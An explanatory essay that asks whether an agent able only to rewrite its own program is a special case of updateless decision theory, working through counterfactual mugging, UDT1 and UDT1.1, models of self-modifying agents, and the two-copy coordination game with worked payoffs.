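# Are self-modification policies a special case of updateless decision theory?

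## What does an updateless agent choose, and what changes if it can only choose self-modifications?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among options with uncertain results. An agent is anything that takes in information and returns an output, such as a person, a company or a computer program. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) proposed what became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). An agent that follows UDT works out which plan looked best before it received any information, then carries out its part of that plan, whatever it has learned since.

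Computer programs can also rewrite the procedure by which they choose, which people cannot easily do. A program that rewrites itself settles in one act how it will respond to many later situations, which looks a lot like choosing a plan. If an agent's only possible act is to rewrite itself, either UDT already covers it, once somebody fills in the details, or it needs its own optimisation rule. To decide which is true, we need an exact statement of what a UDT agent maximises.

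### Expected utility, priors and policies

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. To find an option's expected utility, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability given that option, and adds up the results. If the agent's utility equals the dollars it receives, a one-in-three chance of $30 has an expected utility of 10 and so beats a certain $8.

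An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before it observes anything. Updating means replacing the prior with new probabilities after an observation. Suppose an urn holds five red and five white balls. The prior probability that the second ball drawn is red is one half. If the agent sees that the first ball is red, it knows that four of the remaining nine are red, so it lowers the probability to four ninths.

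A policy is a mapping from every input the agent might receive to the output it would give. "Take the umbrella" is an action, while "take the umbrella if the forecast is rain, and otherwise leave it" is a policy. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, use the term "policy selection" for decision theories that compare policies rather than actions after an observation. The two methods usually agree, because the best policy is usually to respond to what one has learned. When they disagree, policy selection has the advantage. An agent that selects policies can always imitate one that updates, because "do whatever looks best after updating" is itself a policy, but the reverse is not always possible.

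### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Vladimir Nesov, 2009) gives the standard example of disagreement. Omega, an honest being that can predict the agent's decisions, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 when asked. The agent learns of the arrangement only after the coin has landed tails and Omega is asking for the money.

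Dai turned the story into a short program. The agent starts with $100, and Omega asks for money on heads and gives the reward on tails, the reverse of Nesov's version. With a perfect predictor, the balances are as follows.

| Policy | Balance on heads | Balance on tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse when asked | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Before the toss, the expected value of paying is $4,950 higher than that of refusing, which matches Nesov's calculation. If the agent sees heads and updates, it ignores the tails column and compares losing $100 with losing nothing. It therefore refuses, and because Omega can foresee this, the agent gets no reward when the coin lands tails. LessWrong's reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* classes this reversal as dynamic inconsistency, because an agent able to commit early would commit to a different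 choice from the one it makes in the moment.

Many readers have found it absurd to pay. One commenter on Nesov's post objected that Omega has already tossed the coin and the agent has lost, so the $100 buys nothing. The usual reply is that anyone who wants to be the sort of agent that pays should pay when asked. Both sides have the arithmetic right, but they disagree about whether the agent should choose from its standpoint before the toss or from its standpoint after learning that it lost. UDT assumes the earlier standpoint.

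The answer also depends on the agent's prior. Another commenter invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to agents who would refuse Omega, and imagined a box that contains No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. A third calculated that, with a reward of 10 and a payment of 1, paying Omega is the better policy only if p is below 9/29, or about 31 per cent. An agent that thought No-mega likely enough would keep its money and still be updateless.

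Paying can be the better choice even if Omega is an imperfect predictor. Dai requires only that paying raises the chance of a favourable prediction "by a sufficiently large margin", which can be calculated from his figures. Let a be the probability that Omega predicts payment if the agent pays, and b the probability that it predicts payment if the agent refuses. Paying is then worth 50 + 5,000a on average and refusing is worth 100 + 5,000b, so paying is better whenever a exceeds b by more than one percentage point.

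A UDT agent still responds to evidence. In Dai's second example, the agent must state the probability of red before each draw from an urn of ten balls, and it earns a logarithmic score for accuracy. The policy with the best average score over all orders of drawing is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. In Dai's sample run the agent says 0.5, then 0.444 after one red ball and 0.375 after two, exactly as an updating agent would. The observations change the agent's output because the best policy uses them, but the agent still judges policies by its original probabilities.

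### The two rules

Dai describes the agent as an algorithm S that receives a string X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return a string Y. He models the universe as a program that calls S as a subroutine. The choice of Y determines how every such program continues after it calls S with input X. The choice also matters in programs that never call S but contain another computation whose output is correlated with that of S. For example, on tails nobody asks the agent for anything, but Omega's prediction still depends on what S would return on heads. This is logical dependence, in which the output of one computation carries information about the output of another without causal contact between them. Dai gives the agent a component called a "mathematical intuition" to estimate these dependences, but he leaves open how it works.

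In a short note from 2011, McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, put the proposal into stricter notation. The original version, UDT1, has these ingredients: a set of possible inputs X, a set of possible outputs Y, and a sequence of world programs P1, P2 and so on. Each program has a set of execution histories, which are the ways it might run. E stands for a combination of histories, one for each program, and the utility function U gives every such combination a number. The mathematical intuition is a function M. Its value M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the world programs would run as E describes if the algorithm returned Y on input X. For any fixed X and Y, these probabilities add up to 1. When the agent receives X, it computes for every possible output

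EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) U(E),

where the sum runs over all the combinations E, and it returns the output with the highest total.

Counterfactual mugging can be written in this form. There is one input, "heads", and two outputs, paying and refusing. P1 is the world where the coin lands heads, P2 is the world where it lands tails, and only the final balances matter. U(E) is half the balance in P1 plus half the balance in P2. With a perfect predictor, M gives probability 1 to the balances (0, 10,100) if the agent pays and to (100, 100) if it refuses. The sum is therefore 5,050 for paying and 100 for refusing.

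The coin's fifty-fifty odds are in U, not M. Dai allows for this: if the agent's preferences about one world program do not depend on what happens in another, they split into a probability distribution over the programs and a utility for each program's run. M covers uncertainty about how the programs would run given a choice. The input X appears in M only to mark which call to S the agent is answering, never as evidence that one world is more likely than another. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, state the same rule in more familiar terms and call it UDT 1.0. Facing observation o, the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility under its prior, on the supposition that its policy answers o with that action.

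Dai revised the rule in 2010, after he had found a coordination game between two copies of an agent that UDT1 could not be relied on to solve. In McAllister's notation the revision, UDT1.1, adds a set I of mappings that the algorithm might be carrying out. Each mapping f assigns an output to every input. M now takes two arguments instead of three: M(f, E) is the probability that the world programs would run as E describes if the algorithm implemented f. The agent computes for every mapping

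EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E),

finds the mapping f* with the highest total, and on input X returns f*(X). The search for f* does not depend on any input, so the agent can carry it out once and afterwards simply look up its answers.

Under UDT1, M takes a single input and a single output. If the world programs also call S on other inputs, M has to include an estimate of what S will return for them, even though the agent has not yet worked that out. Under UDT1.1, M needs no such estimate because f already specifies every response. However, UDT1.1 has to search more options. For ten inputs with two possible outputs each, UDT1 compares two outputs whenever it runs, whereas UDT1.1 compares 1,024 mappings. The two rules give the same result in counterfactual mugging because there is only one input, so choosing an output is the same as choosing a policy.

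Both rules depend on an M that nobody knows how to build in general. McAllister notes that the formalism doesn't even specify how much access M has to the source code of the world programs, and LessWrong lists how to treat uncertainty about logic and mathematics properly as an unfinished problem. Any claim about what UDT implies in a given problem therefore assumes that M gets the dependencies in that problem right.

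### An agent whose only outputs are programs

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that any agent that is part of its environment and has versatile enough actuators could in principle change its own source code. Self-modification is one of many options for such an agent, while the self-modification-only agent can choose nothing else.

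The literature has no settled definition of an agent that can only choose self-modifications. The definition used here is adapted from Dai's set-up and is not Dai's own. The agent is an algorithm S that can only return the text of a program, q. The world program calls S, receives q, and from then on runs q wherever it would have run S. Later inputs go to q, and q's outputs are the agent's acts. For example, S can't return "give $100", but it can return a program that gives $100 when the input is "heads".

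The restriction applies to S and does not automatically pass to q. If every successor could only write a further successor, none would ever hand over the $100, so accepting Omega's offer would be impossible. If only S is restricted, counterfactual mugging poses no difficulty as long as S runs before the toss. Suppose S can write either a program that pays on heads or one that refuses, and Omega correctly predicts what the chosen program would do. The programs are worth 5,050 and 100 respectively, as before, so S writes the one that pays.

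Demski and colleagues define self-modification more narrowly, for agents that can also take ordinary actions. In their model, a self-modifying action overwrites particular entries of the agent's policy, each of which pairs an observation with an action. They concede that editing source code would be more realistic. They fix the list of actions in advance, because a list of every possible change to the policy would grow without end. They also exclude sets of actions that loop forever or whose combined effect depends on their order, and they assume that every modification works. They say they are not convinced that this is the best treatment.

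Program texts avoid only the first of these problems, because there are finitely many texts up to any given length. S might write a program that passes each new input back to a copy of S, in which case no action ever follows, or it might write a program that crashes. M has to assign probabilities to these results too.

The definition still doesn't specify when S first runs. If S runs before the coin toss, it can write a program that responds to either outcome. If S first runs after the coin has landed heads, "heads" is an input to S itself, and the program it writes can act only on later inputs. Timing matters for another reason if the agent updates. Julian Stastny's *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) explains that when such an agent modifies itself, it takes on the commitments it would endorse at that time, so an early modification and a late one can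 produce different successors.

The definition also doesn't settle what other parties can see or predict, which can determine whether a successor that pays is the best choice. Omega might read q, or it might have only S and need to work out which program S would write before predicting what that program would do. Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmailer in the second position. The blackmailer has an agent's original source code and knows that the agent has a chance to rewrite itself before the threat, so predicting the agent's response requires predicting how it will rewrite itself. Omega's guess might also have no connection with either program. In the notation above, a then equals b, and a successor that pays is worth 50 less on average than one that refuses.

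The definition still doesn't specify how much time, money or computing power a rewrite may use up. Demski and colleagues remove this issue with an assumption called Policy Fairness. They pair every self-modifying action with a version that looks identical from outside but changes nothing. For example, a robot might only pretend to take a soldering iron to its own circuits. The effective policy is the one that results after all modifications have taken effect and each self-modifying action has been replaced by its look-alike. Policy Fairness states that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. A fee for rewriting violates the assumption, as does an observer who punishes agents for having rewritten themselves.

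The nearest precedent for an agent that chooses its own program shows how much these gaps can matter. In 2010, Ben Goertzel proposed that an agent should ask what it would do if a superintelligent "Master Programmer" had reprogrammed it to maximise its utility averaged over possible worlds. A commenter under the 2012 forum post *Counterfactual Reprogramming Decision Theory* found the timing unclear, because the new program seemed in some places to have been in force since the beginning of time and in others to replace the agent at the moment of decision. The commenter also could not tell whether the procedure that picks the program is part of the modelled world. They read Goertzel's rule as counting only worlds consistent with what the agent now knows, and concluded that his agent would keep its $100 in counterfactual mugging, although Goertzel's discussion of the problem includes the case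 where the coin lands the other way. If the commenter's reading is correct, an agent can choose among whole programs and still not be updateless.

### Three senses of "special case"

The claim that self-modification policies are a special case of UDT may be about form, behaviour or value. The claim about form is that filling in the general theory's parameters, with program texts as the set of outputs, gives the restricted agent. The claim about behaviour is that the restricted agent, through its successor, ends up acting as an unrestricted UDT agent would. The claim about value is that the restricted agent achieves the same expected utility as the unrestricted one.

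In a variant of counterfactual mugging, S fits the form of UDT1 but does worse than an unrestricted UDT agent. Suppose that S first runs after the coin has landed heads, and that Omega accepts only an immediate answer and leaves before any new program can run. UDT1 still applies to S, with "heads" as the input, program texts as the outputs, and M and U unchanged. But no program text is a payment, so Omega correctly predicts that S will not pay, and every text has an expected utility of 100. An unrestricted UDT agent pays and has an expected utility of 5,050. S maximises the right sum, but its set of outputs lacks the best one, which lowers its expected utility by 4,950. If Omega stayed long enough to put its request to the new program, S could write a program that pays, and the loss would disappear.

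S can also behave like an unrestricted agent and still get less expected utility. Suppose again that S runs before the toss, but rewriting itself now costs $30, due at the end whichever way the coin lands. S still writes the program that pays, which treats Omega just as an unrestricted agent would. But its average balance is now $5,020, while an unrestricted agent that pays without rewriting itself keeps the full $5,050. Conversely, if a successor gives an odd answer to an input that never arrives, and nobody tries to predict that answer, its policy differs from f* but its expected utility is the same.

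Under UDT1.1, if the unrestricted agent can implement every mapping open to the restricted agent and others besides, and M and U give the same results for the shared mappings in both cases, then the unrestricted agent's maximum is at least as high as the restricted agent's. The restriction may lower the value the agent can achieve or leave it unchanged, but can raise it only in a world that rewards agents for having fewer options.

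## Can a self-modification be treated as one more output?

UDT1 does not specify the set of outputs, Y. McAllister lists Y among the things a user must specify before there is an algorithm to run, and he puts no condition on what an output may be. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai requires only that an output be a string. A program text is a string, so Y can consist entirely of program texts.

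In this theory, the world program alone determines what effects an output has. In Dai's code for counterfactual mugging, the agent loses $100 because a line of the world program compares the string that S returned with "give $100" and subtracts 100 from the balance if they match. For the self-modification-only agent, the world program instead treats the returned string q as a program. On heads, it runs q with the input "heads" and subtracts 100 if q returns "give $100". On tails, it applies Omega's predictor to q, whereas Dai's version applies it to S.

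M then does for program texts what it did for ordinary acts. With q written in place of Y, McAllister's formula becomes

EU_X(q) = Σ M(X, q, E) U(E).

S returns the text with the highest total. Neither McAllister nor Dai gives this derivation, but it uses only their definitions and needs no extra rule for self-modification.

The maximisation may have no solution, because there are infinitely many program texts and an infinite set need not have a best member. Suppose that for every positive whole number n there is a text that returns n, and that choosing it gives the agent a utility of 1 − 1/n. A text that returns a larger number is always better, so no text is best. Limiting the length of the texts leaves finitely many, which guarantees a best choice. When the same worry came up about UDT in general, Nesov replied that Dai's formula defines an optimal decision but does not describe how to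 compute one, so an agent with limited resources can look for a good approximation.

M's task is also harder, because it must now predict what an arbitrary program will do, including whether the program will ever stop. No algorithm can determine this correctly for all programs. M only has to return probabilities, but for a sufficiently strange q they will be little better than guesses. The formula still applies, but the restricted agent depends even more heavily on M, which nobody knows how to build.

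Computability theory separately supports treating self-modification as nothing new. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) proves that one fixed program can reproduce the output of any effective process in which a program revises itself. The fixed program computes the starting state, simulates the process one transition at a time, and returns whatever the process returns, or runs forever if the process never stops. The proof sets no limit on the number of revisions and covers changes to the component that makes the improvements. Given enough time, an agent that never modifies itself can therefore return any answer that a chain of successors would return.

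However, the theorem covers only an agent's answers, not the time or computation it takes to reach them. The same paper describes an agent that stores its answers to a range of questions in a table and looks them up when the questions recur. This makes the agent faster but doesn't enable it to solve any new problem. Speed can greatly affect expected utility, and so can anything an observer notices about how the agent arrived at its answer.

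The argument from the open output set therefore shows only that self-modification policies are formally a special case of updateless decision theory. McAllister's definition also allows a set Y whose only member is the string "refuse". An agent with that output set maximises EU_X too, but it has only one output to choose from.

### Turning actions into modifications

The translation also works in the other direction. For any action a, let m(a) be the program "do a now, then continue as before". If an ordinary agent would sell a share, the restricted agent S can write a program that sells the share at its first step and then passes the next input back to S. S can then write another such program, and so imitate the ordinary agent one action at a time. Each new program has to contain or call the code it returns to. This is possible because programs can be written to reproduce their own text;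 such programs are called quines. Demski and colleagues use the same technique to make sense of a decision rule that refers to the agent's own policy.

Whether the imitation succeeds depends on the world program. Call m(a) an exact counterpart of a if it has the same expected utility, given the agent's current input. This holds if the modification itself loses no utility, the new program carries out a faithfully at the moment when the ordinary agent would have acted, and other parties respond to m(a) as they would have responded to a. The restricted agent can do at least as well as the ordinary one if the ordinary agent's best action has an exact counterpart. If it's also true that no program has higher expected utility than that action, the two agents do equally well.

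In general, the cost of the restriction is

loss = (highest EU_X over actions) − (highest EU_X over programs).

Suppose an agent owns a painting, and the agent's utility equals the money it ends up with. A dealer offers 100 now, and an auction next month would bring 60 on average. An ordinary agent sells to the dealer. The table gives the best program for the restricted agent under various assumptions.

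| Conditions for rewriting | Best program | Expected utility | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free and immediate, with a counterpart for both actions | Sell to the dealer | 100 | 0 |
| Every rewrite costs 15 | Sell to the dealer | 85 | 15 |
| The dealer program costs 50 and the auction program costs 5 | Send to auction | 55 | 45 |
| Rewriting takes an hour, and the dealer waits that long with probability 0.7 | Sell to the dealer if still there, otherwise send to auction | 88 | 12 |
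| No program can sell to the dealer | Send to auction | 60 | 40 |
| No program can use the auction | Sell to the dealer | 100 | 0 |

A uniform fee, such as the $30 fee in counterfactual mugging, doesn't change the agent's choice, but unequal fees can. With a fee of 50 for the dealer program, selling to the dealer is worth only 50, so the agent chooses the auction, which is worth 55.

With a delay, the dealer may leave before the successor starts, so the agent includes an instruction in S for that case, which the ordinary agent did not need. If the dealer waits with probability 0.7, the expected payoff is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 = 88, compared with 100 if the dealer were certain to wait. For any probability p that the dealer waits, the expected loss is 40(1 − p).

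A missing counterpart makes the agent worse off only if the agent would have wanted the action. The agent loses 40 if the dealer insists on dealing with the original program, but loses nothing if the auction house does, because it was never going to use the auction.

UDT1 applies unchanged in all six cases. The modeller includes the fees in U, and the delay and the dealer's insistence in the world program. However, UDT1 gives no reason to expect their effects to be small.

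### When having fewer options pays

An agent cannot gain by losing options as long as M and U stay the same. But M describes how the world responds to the agent, so if somebody in the world examines the agent's set of options, changing that set also changes M. The restricted and unrestricted agents are then maximising different functions, and the unrestricted one may do worse.

Suppose an employer wants an agent to look after a safe. The safe obeys only direct commands from the program the employer originally installed. An ordinary agent could open it, but an agent that can only write successors could not, because none of its outputs is a command and the safe ignores its successors. The employer pays 50 to an agent that cannot open the safe. An agent that can open it needs a supervisor, whose wage of 30 comes out of the agent's pay, leaving 20. An agent that robs the safe forfeits its pay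 and keeps 10.

The ordinary agent does best by leaving the safe alone, which earns it 20. The restricted agent also leaves the safe alone but earns 50. The difference comes entirely from an option that neither agent would use.

This advantage disappears if the employer can predict the ordinary agent's policy as well as Omega can, because the employer would then dismiss the supervisor and pay both agents 50. A UDT agent already benefits from being predictable, so the restriction helps only if others respond to what the agent is able to do and not just to what it would do. The advantage also disappears if the ordinary agent can disable its own access to the safe, at no cost, before the employer inspects it. In that case the agent benefits from having self-modifications among its outputs, but it can have them without giving up its other outputs.

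Demski and colleagues, following Eliezer Yudkowsky, call a decision problem fair if success in it depends only on the agent's rationality. A fair problem may penalise agents for walking east, since they can walk in another direction, but not for running on the wrong processor or being written in C++ instead of Python. By that standard the employer's rule is probably unfair, because it penalises the ordinary agent for an ability it never uses. But the rule is reasonable, because checking whether a machine has access to a safe is much easier than finding out what the machine would do with that access. A theory that covers only fair problems would leave out many situations in which people deliberately limit what an agent can do.

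### A model in which the ordinary agent is the special case

UDT allows outputs of any kind, and self-modification is the case where the outputs are program texts. Everitt and colleagues instead start with an agent that chooses its next policy at every step. Each action in their model pairs a world action, such as moving an arm, with the name of a policy. The world action affects the environment, which returns a percept, or what the agent observes next. The named policy then chooses the next pair. An agent that names its current policy leaves itself unchanged.

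The full definition consists of a finite set of world actions, a set of percepts, a non-empty set of names, and a function that assigns a policy to each name. Everitt and colleagues suggest program texts as the natural choice for the names, with an interpreter as the function.

Policies need names because the policies themselves cannot all be available as choices. A history in this model records which policies the agent has chosen so far, so if agents could choose any policy, there would be at least as many histories as policies. But a policy has to give a response to every history, so even with only two possible responses to each, there are more policies than histories. This is a contradiction, so some policies must lack names, and no agent can select them.

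If the set of names has only one member, the agent has to keep its initial policy forever, and the model reduces to the standard one without self-modification. In this model, the ordinary agent is therefore a special case of the self-modifying agent.

The pairing of actions with policies is older than this model. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), a self-modifying policy function takes a history and returns an action and the policy function to use afterwards. That paper also describes a model by Orseau and Ring that is closer to the self-modification-only agent. In that model, the agent evaluates candidate programs and adopts the one with the highest value as its program for the next step. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) also pairs world actions with policy names, and gives the agent unlimited power to modify itself. This assumption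 covers the worst case, so a limit on how badly such an agent can perform also holds for agents that have fewer modifications available.

An agent that can only modify itself fits badly into the model of Everitt and colleagues. The obvious way to represent it is to make "do nothing" its only world action, but the set of world actions is the same at every step, so its successors could do nothing either. Everitt and colleagues also assume "modification independence", meaning that neither the probability of the next percept nor the utility of a history depends on which policies the agent has named. Under that assumption, an agent whose only world action was to do nothing would get the same expected utility whatever policy it named.

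A better representation is an agent that must do nothing at the first step except name a successor, which can act freely from the second step on. The agent then loses one step. Utility in this model is a sum over time, in which each step's weight is a constant fraction of the previous step's. Suppose that fraction is 0.9, and the agent gets 1 for every step on which it works and 0 for every idle step. An ordinary agent that works from the beginning gets 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. An agent that spends its first step choosing a successor gets 9.

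More seriously for the comparison with UDT, modification independence removes exactly the problems in which updateless and updating agents choose differently, since in those problems other parties respond to what the agent would do. Omega could not reward an agent for choosing a successor that would pay, because the reward would reach the agent as a percept, and percepts cannot depend on the policy the agent named. For the same reason, nobody could charge a fee for rewriting. Everitt and colleagues regard the assumption as mainly technical, and reasonable if the agent's internals are shielded from its environment. It suits their purpose of finding out when agents would want to modify themselves.

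Whether a change counts as a self-modification depends on how the agent is described. Standard learning algorithms such as Q-learning respond differently to the same situation as they gain experience, but Everitt and colleagues do not count this as self-modification. A single policy that takes the whole history into account already prescribes each change. Another theorist could describe each change as the choice of a new policy, and the algorithm's behaviour would not show which description was right.

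### Does a theory that includes everything explain anything?

Nesov suggested a version of UDT that comes very close to the self-modification-only agent. In a forum discussion of UDT1.1, he said he thought a program would specify a strategy better than a mapping would, because a strategy can be interactive. It may receive an input, return an output and then receive another input that depends on that output. Dai replied that an input in his theory includes the agent's entire memory, so a mapping can respond to everything that has happened so far. Nesov accepted this, but doubted whether it made sense to separate inputs from outputs if either could be anything. He proposed making the whole strategy the only product of decision-making and treating its interpretation as a separate question. The world program interprets the strategy that such an agent returns, just as it runs q.

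Early in the debate, Nesov also called UDT, understood as choosing a whole strategy, a rather vacuous proposal. It makes an agent reflectively consistent, meaning that the agent does not want to replace its own way of deciding, but only more or less by definition. It leaves open what the agent should prefer and how it should find the best strategy. A reply in the same exchange defended Dai's version on the ground that it reaches the right decision locally, without fixing a strategy once and for all from a privileged standpoint.

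Nesov's complaint is justified as long as the parameters are free. Everitt and colleagues observe that, without self-modification, every policy is optimal for some utility function, namely one that gives full utility whenever the latest action agrees with the policy and none otherwise. The choice of M allows similar freedom. In counterfactual mugging, UDT1 would refuse to pay if M wrongly predicted balances of $0 and $10,100 after a refusal, and $100 and $100 after a payment. Nesov also raised this objection against McAllister, arguing that a suitable M can make a UDT1 agent take any action available to it, including the worst. If we can choose Y, M and U as we like, calling an agent a case of UDT1 rules out no behaviour, whether its outputs are actions or programs.

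The theory has consequences once its parameters are fixed, which is why updateless and updating agents give Omega different answers. They also differ when the outputs are programs. Suppose the coin has landed heads and Omega will make its request to whatever successor the agent writes. UDT1 writes a program that pays, whereas an updating agent writes one that refuses. Each agent chooses the program with the highest expected utility, but they calculate it using different probabilities. Including programs among the outputs adds nothing to the substance of the theory, which lies in how it evaluates them.

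Fitting a new case into an old theory can still be useful, because anything true of every case in the theory is also true of the new one. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* uses its simulation result this way. No fixed program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine for any given program whether it will ever stop. Since a fixed program can simulate any self-revising one, no self-revising program with the same resources can solve it either.

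Learning theory has a comparable example. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) treats changes to a learner's algorithm as a structured kind of policy selection within the standard theory. It also examines when self-modification is safe for learning. A learner chooses its rule from a class of candidates, and under suitable conditions the rule is guaranteed to work about as well on new data as on the data it learned from, wherever the data come from. A learner that can modify itself may be able to reach new classes. The paper proves that the guarantee survives if and only if all the reachable classes, taken together, have bounded capacity, which means roughly that there is a limit to the variety of patterns they can fit. Treating self-modification as policy selection therefore leads to a condition that some self-modifying learners meet and others fail.

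It is harder to find a theorem about UDT that carries over to the self-modification-only agent. Demski and colleagues prove that, under Policy Fairness, UDT1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modifications, because any such policy is worth exactly as much as its effective policy, which contains none. An agent that can both act and modify itself would thus lose nothing by giving up self-modification. The proof cannot be reversed to show that giving up ordinary actions is also harmless, because it replaces each self-modification with an ordinary action that looks the same from outside, and the self-modification-only agent lacks those actions.

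## Does choosing a modification remove the need to optimise over whole policies?

Demski and colleagues' proof concerns UDT1.1, whereas the self-modification-only agent has so far used UDT1. A program specifies a response to every later input, so an agent that outputs programs might seem to get the benefits of searching over whole policies while using the simpler UDT1. The game that led Dai to revise UDT1 tests this idea.

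### The two-copy game

Omega copies an agent and tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2. Each copy then chooses option A or option B without communicating with the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different options and nothing if they choose the same one. The copies have the same source code, and each cares about the total, so each values success at $20.

People find this game easy. One commenter said that pairing 1 with A and 2 with B simply came to mind, and that the other copy would probably think of it too. Dai agreed that the answer is easy to find, but wanted to know whether an agent could reach it by working out what its own choice implies about the other copy's choice, which is how UDT1 is supposed to coordinate. Until then he had assumed that an agent that found the best output for each input would end up with the best policy, without having to search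 over policies.

Suppose copy 1 is considering A. If choosing A implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and both options are worth nothing. If choosing A implies that copy 2 chooses B, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses A, and both options are worth 20. Either way, copy 1 is indifferent and might as well choose A. But copy 2 runs the same code, so it also chooses A and they get nothing.

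Probabilities between these extremes don't help. If c is the probability that the other copy makes the same choice, A and B are both worth 20(1 − c), so they tie for every value of c. If the tie-break doesn't depend on the label, both copies will choose the same letter. If each copy tossed a coin instead, they would differ half the time and win 10 on average.

UDT1.1 puts the label aside and compares the four possible mappings.

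| Mapping | Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | A | A | $0 |
| AB | A | B | $20 |
| BA | B | A | $20 |
| BB | B | B | $0 |

AB and BA tie, so the agent needs a fixed way to choose between them, such as alphabetical order. Both copies then select AB. Each looks up its own label in that policy, so copy 1 returns A and copy 2 returns B. The tie-break works because the copies use it to agree on a policy, and the same policy can give them different actions. Under UDT1 they used it to choose an action directly, so both chose the same action when they needed to choose different ones.

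UDT1 could also win with a tie-break that depends on a copy's label, such as "copy 1 takes the first option and copy 2 takes the second". But whoever wrote that rule would already have chosen a policy for this game. In a game that rewards the copies for matching, the same rule could make them lose.

### Games without a tie

Problems without ties also support UDT1.1. Suppose somebody tosses a coin, shows an agent the result and asks it to choose between $10 and $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ. The best policy is to choose $20 whatever the coin shows, and UDT1.1 selects it.

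A UDT1 agent that sees heads needs M to estimate what it would do on tails. Let r be the probability that it would ask for $20 on tails, whatever it does on heads. Asking for $20 is worth 20r and asking for $10 is worth 10(1 − r), so the agent asks for $10 if r is below one third. If M's estimate is just as low when the coin lands tails, the agent asks for $10 then too, and the low estimate turns out to be correct.

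Another example comes from a later forum discussion. Alice and Bob, who run the same decision theory, sit in separate rooms with two numbered buttons each. An experimenter tells each of them which button to press, and the instructions may differ. Each wins $500 if both obey, $100 if only one does, and nothing if neither does.

Suppose a UDT1 agent acts only on what it can prove. When told to press button 1, it looks for a proof that everyone wins $500 if all players given that instruction obey it. It can't easily find one, because the other player may have been told to press button 2. A UDT1.1 agent can consider the mapping "press whichever button the experimenter names", which guarantees the $500.

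Another participant objected that an agent using probabilities would not have this difficulty. If the other player obeys with probability q regardless of what this one does, obeying is worth 100 + 400q and disobeying is worth 100q, so obeying is better for every q. How badly UDT1 does in this game therefore depends on what kind of M it has.

UDT1 doesn't need to search over policies if total utility is a sum of parts that each depend on the response to one input, and if, under M, one response isn't evidence about another. Dai's urn problem is roughly like this, because the scores for the separate forecasts add up. In the two-copy game, however, the value of choosing A on input 1 depends on the response to input 2.

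### The dispute over mathematical intuition

Nesov thought Dai's symmetry argument was mistaken. If choosing A on input 1 implies B on input 2, it does not follow that choosing B on input 1 implies A on input 2. Copy 1 will choose only one option, so the supposition that it chooses the other is false, and in logic anything follows from a false supposition. An agent with limited computing power can only assign probabilities to such implications, and Nesov saw no reason for these probabilities to be symmetric.

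Dai replied that something in the algorithm would have to treat the two cases differently, and that he could find nothing in UDT1 that did. Nesov answered that "1" and "2" are different inputs, and that the asymmetry lies inside M and depends on details such as what the agent can prove with its resources. Nesov could be right about this without having shown how to build an agent that wins.

McAllister then constructed an M that would win, using his own notation. Each execution history can be written as a pair of letters, so AB means that copy 1 outputs A and copy 2 outputs B. His M assigns probability 1 to one history in each case.

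| Input | History if the output is A | History if the output is B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AB, worth 20 | BB, worth 0 |
| 2 | AA, worth 0 | AB, worth 20 |

Copy 1 therefore outputs A, copy 2 outputs B, and they win without UDT1.1. McAllister added that the predictions about the rejected options also make sense. If someone made copy 1 alone output B, copy 2 would still output B, and the history would be BB, as M predicts.

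Nesov called this cheating, because McAllister had decided which answer was correct and then chosen M to produce it. McAllister responded with three conditions on M, none of which mentions winning:

- **Certainty:** for each input and output, M gives probability 1 to a single history.
- **Accuracy:** the agent gets the utility that M led it to expect from its actual output.
- **Counterfactual accuracy:** if somebody changed the agent's output on one input and left its other outputs alone, the result would be the history that M predicts for that change.

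If M's predictions are certain, there are 16 possible versions of M, because M can predict either choice by the other copy for each of the four combinations of label and option. McAllister went through the possibilities case by case.

In one branch, M predicts AB if copy 1 outputs A. Suppose it also predicts BB if copy 1 outputs B. Copy 1 then expects 20 from A and 0 from B, so it outputs A. After that, the history will be AA if copy 2 outputs A and AB if it outputs B, and counterfactual accuracy requires M to predict these histories. Copy 2 therefore expects 0 from A and 20 from B, so it outputs B. All of M's predictions are correct, and the copies win.

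Suppose instead that M predicts BA if copy 1 outputs B. Copy 1 then expects 20 from either option and must break the tie. If it chooses A, copy 2 outputs B as before, and they win again. But changing only copy 1's output to B would have given the history BB, whereas M predicted BA, so M fails counterfactual accuracy even though its agent wins. If the tie-break selects B, copy 2 outputs A, and M fails because its prediction for A is wrong.

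In the remaining cases, M predicts AA if copy 1 outputs A. Some of these versions of M are inaccurate because copy 1 expects nothing from either option and then gets 20. One version meets all three conditions, and its agent outputs B on input 1 and A on input 2. In total, only two of the 16 versions meet all three conditions, and both win.

Nesov asked which of the two candidates M would be. He argued that if nothing favours either, M should be uncertain between them. He saw M as a general algorithm for estimating how world programs would run, so nobody could choose its values separately for each game. McAllister replied that a builder could choose between the remaining candidates with a simple tie-break, but he was not optimistic that his conditions would suffice in general.

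The game with the choice between $10 and $20 justifies his caution. An agent might ask for $10 on both heads and tails and have an M that correctly predicts this. The agent then gets the $10 it expects. Changing either answer alone would cause a mismatch and earn nothing, which M also predicts. This M meets all three conditions, yet the agent gets $10 when it could have had $20.

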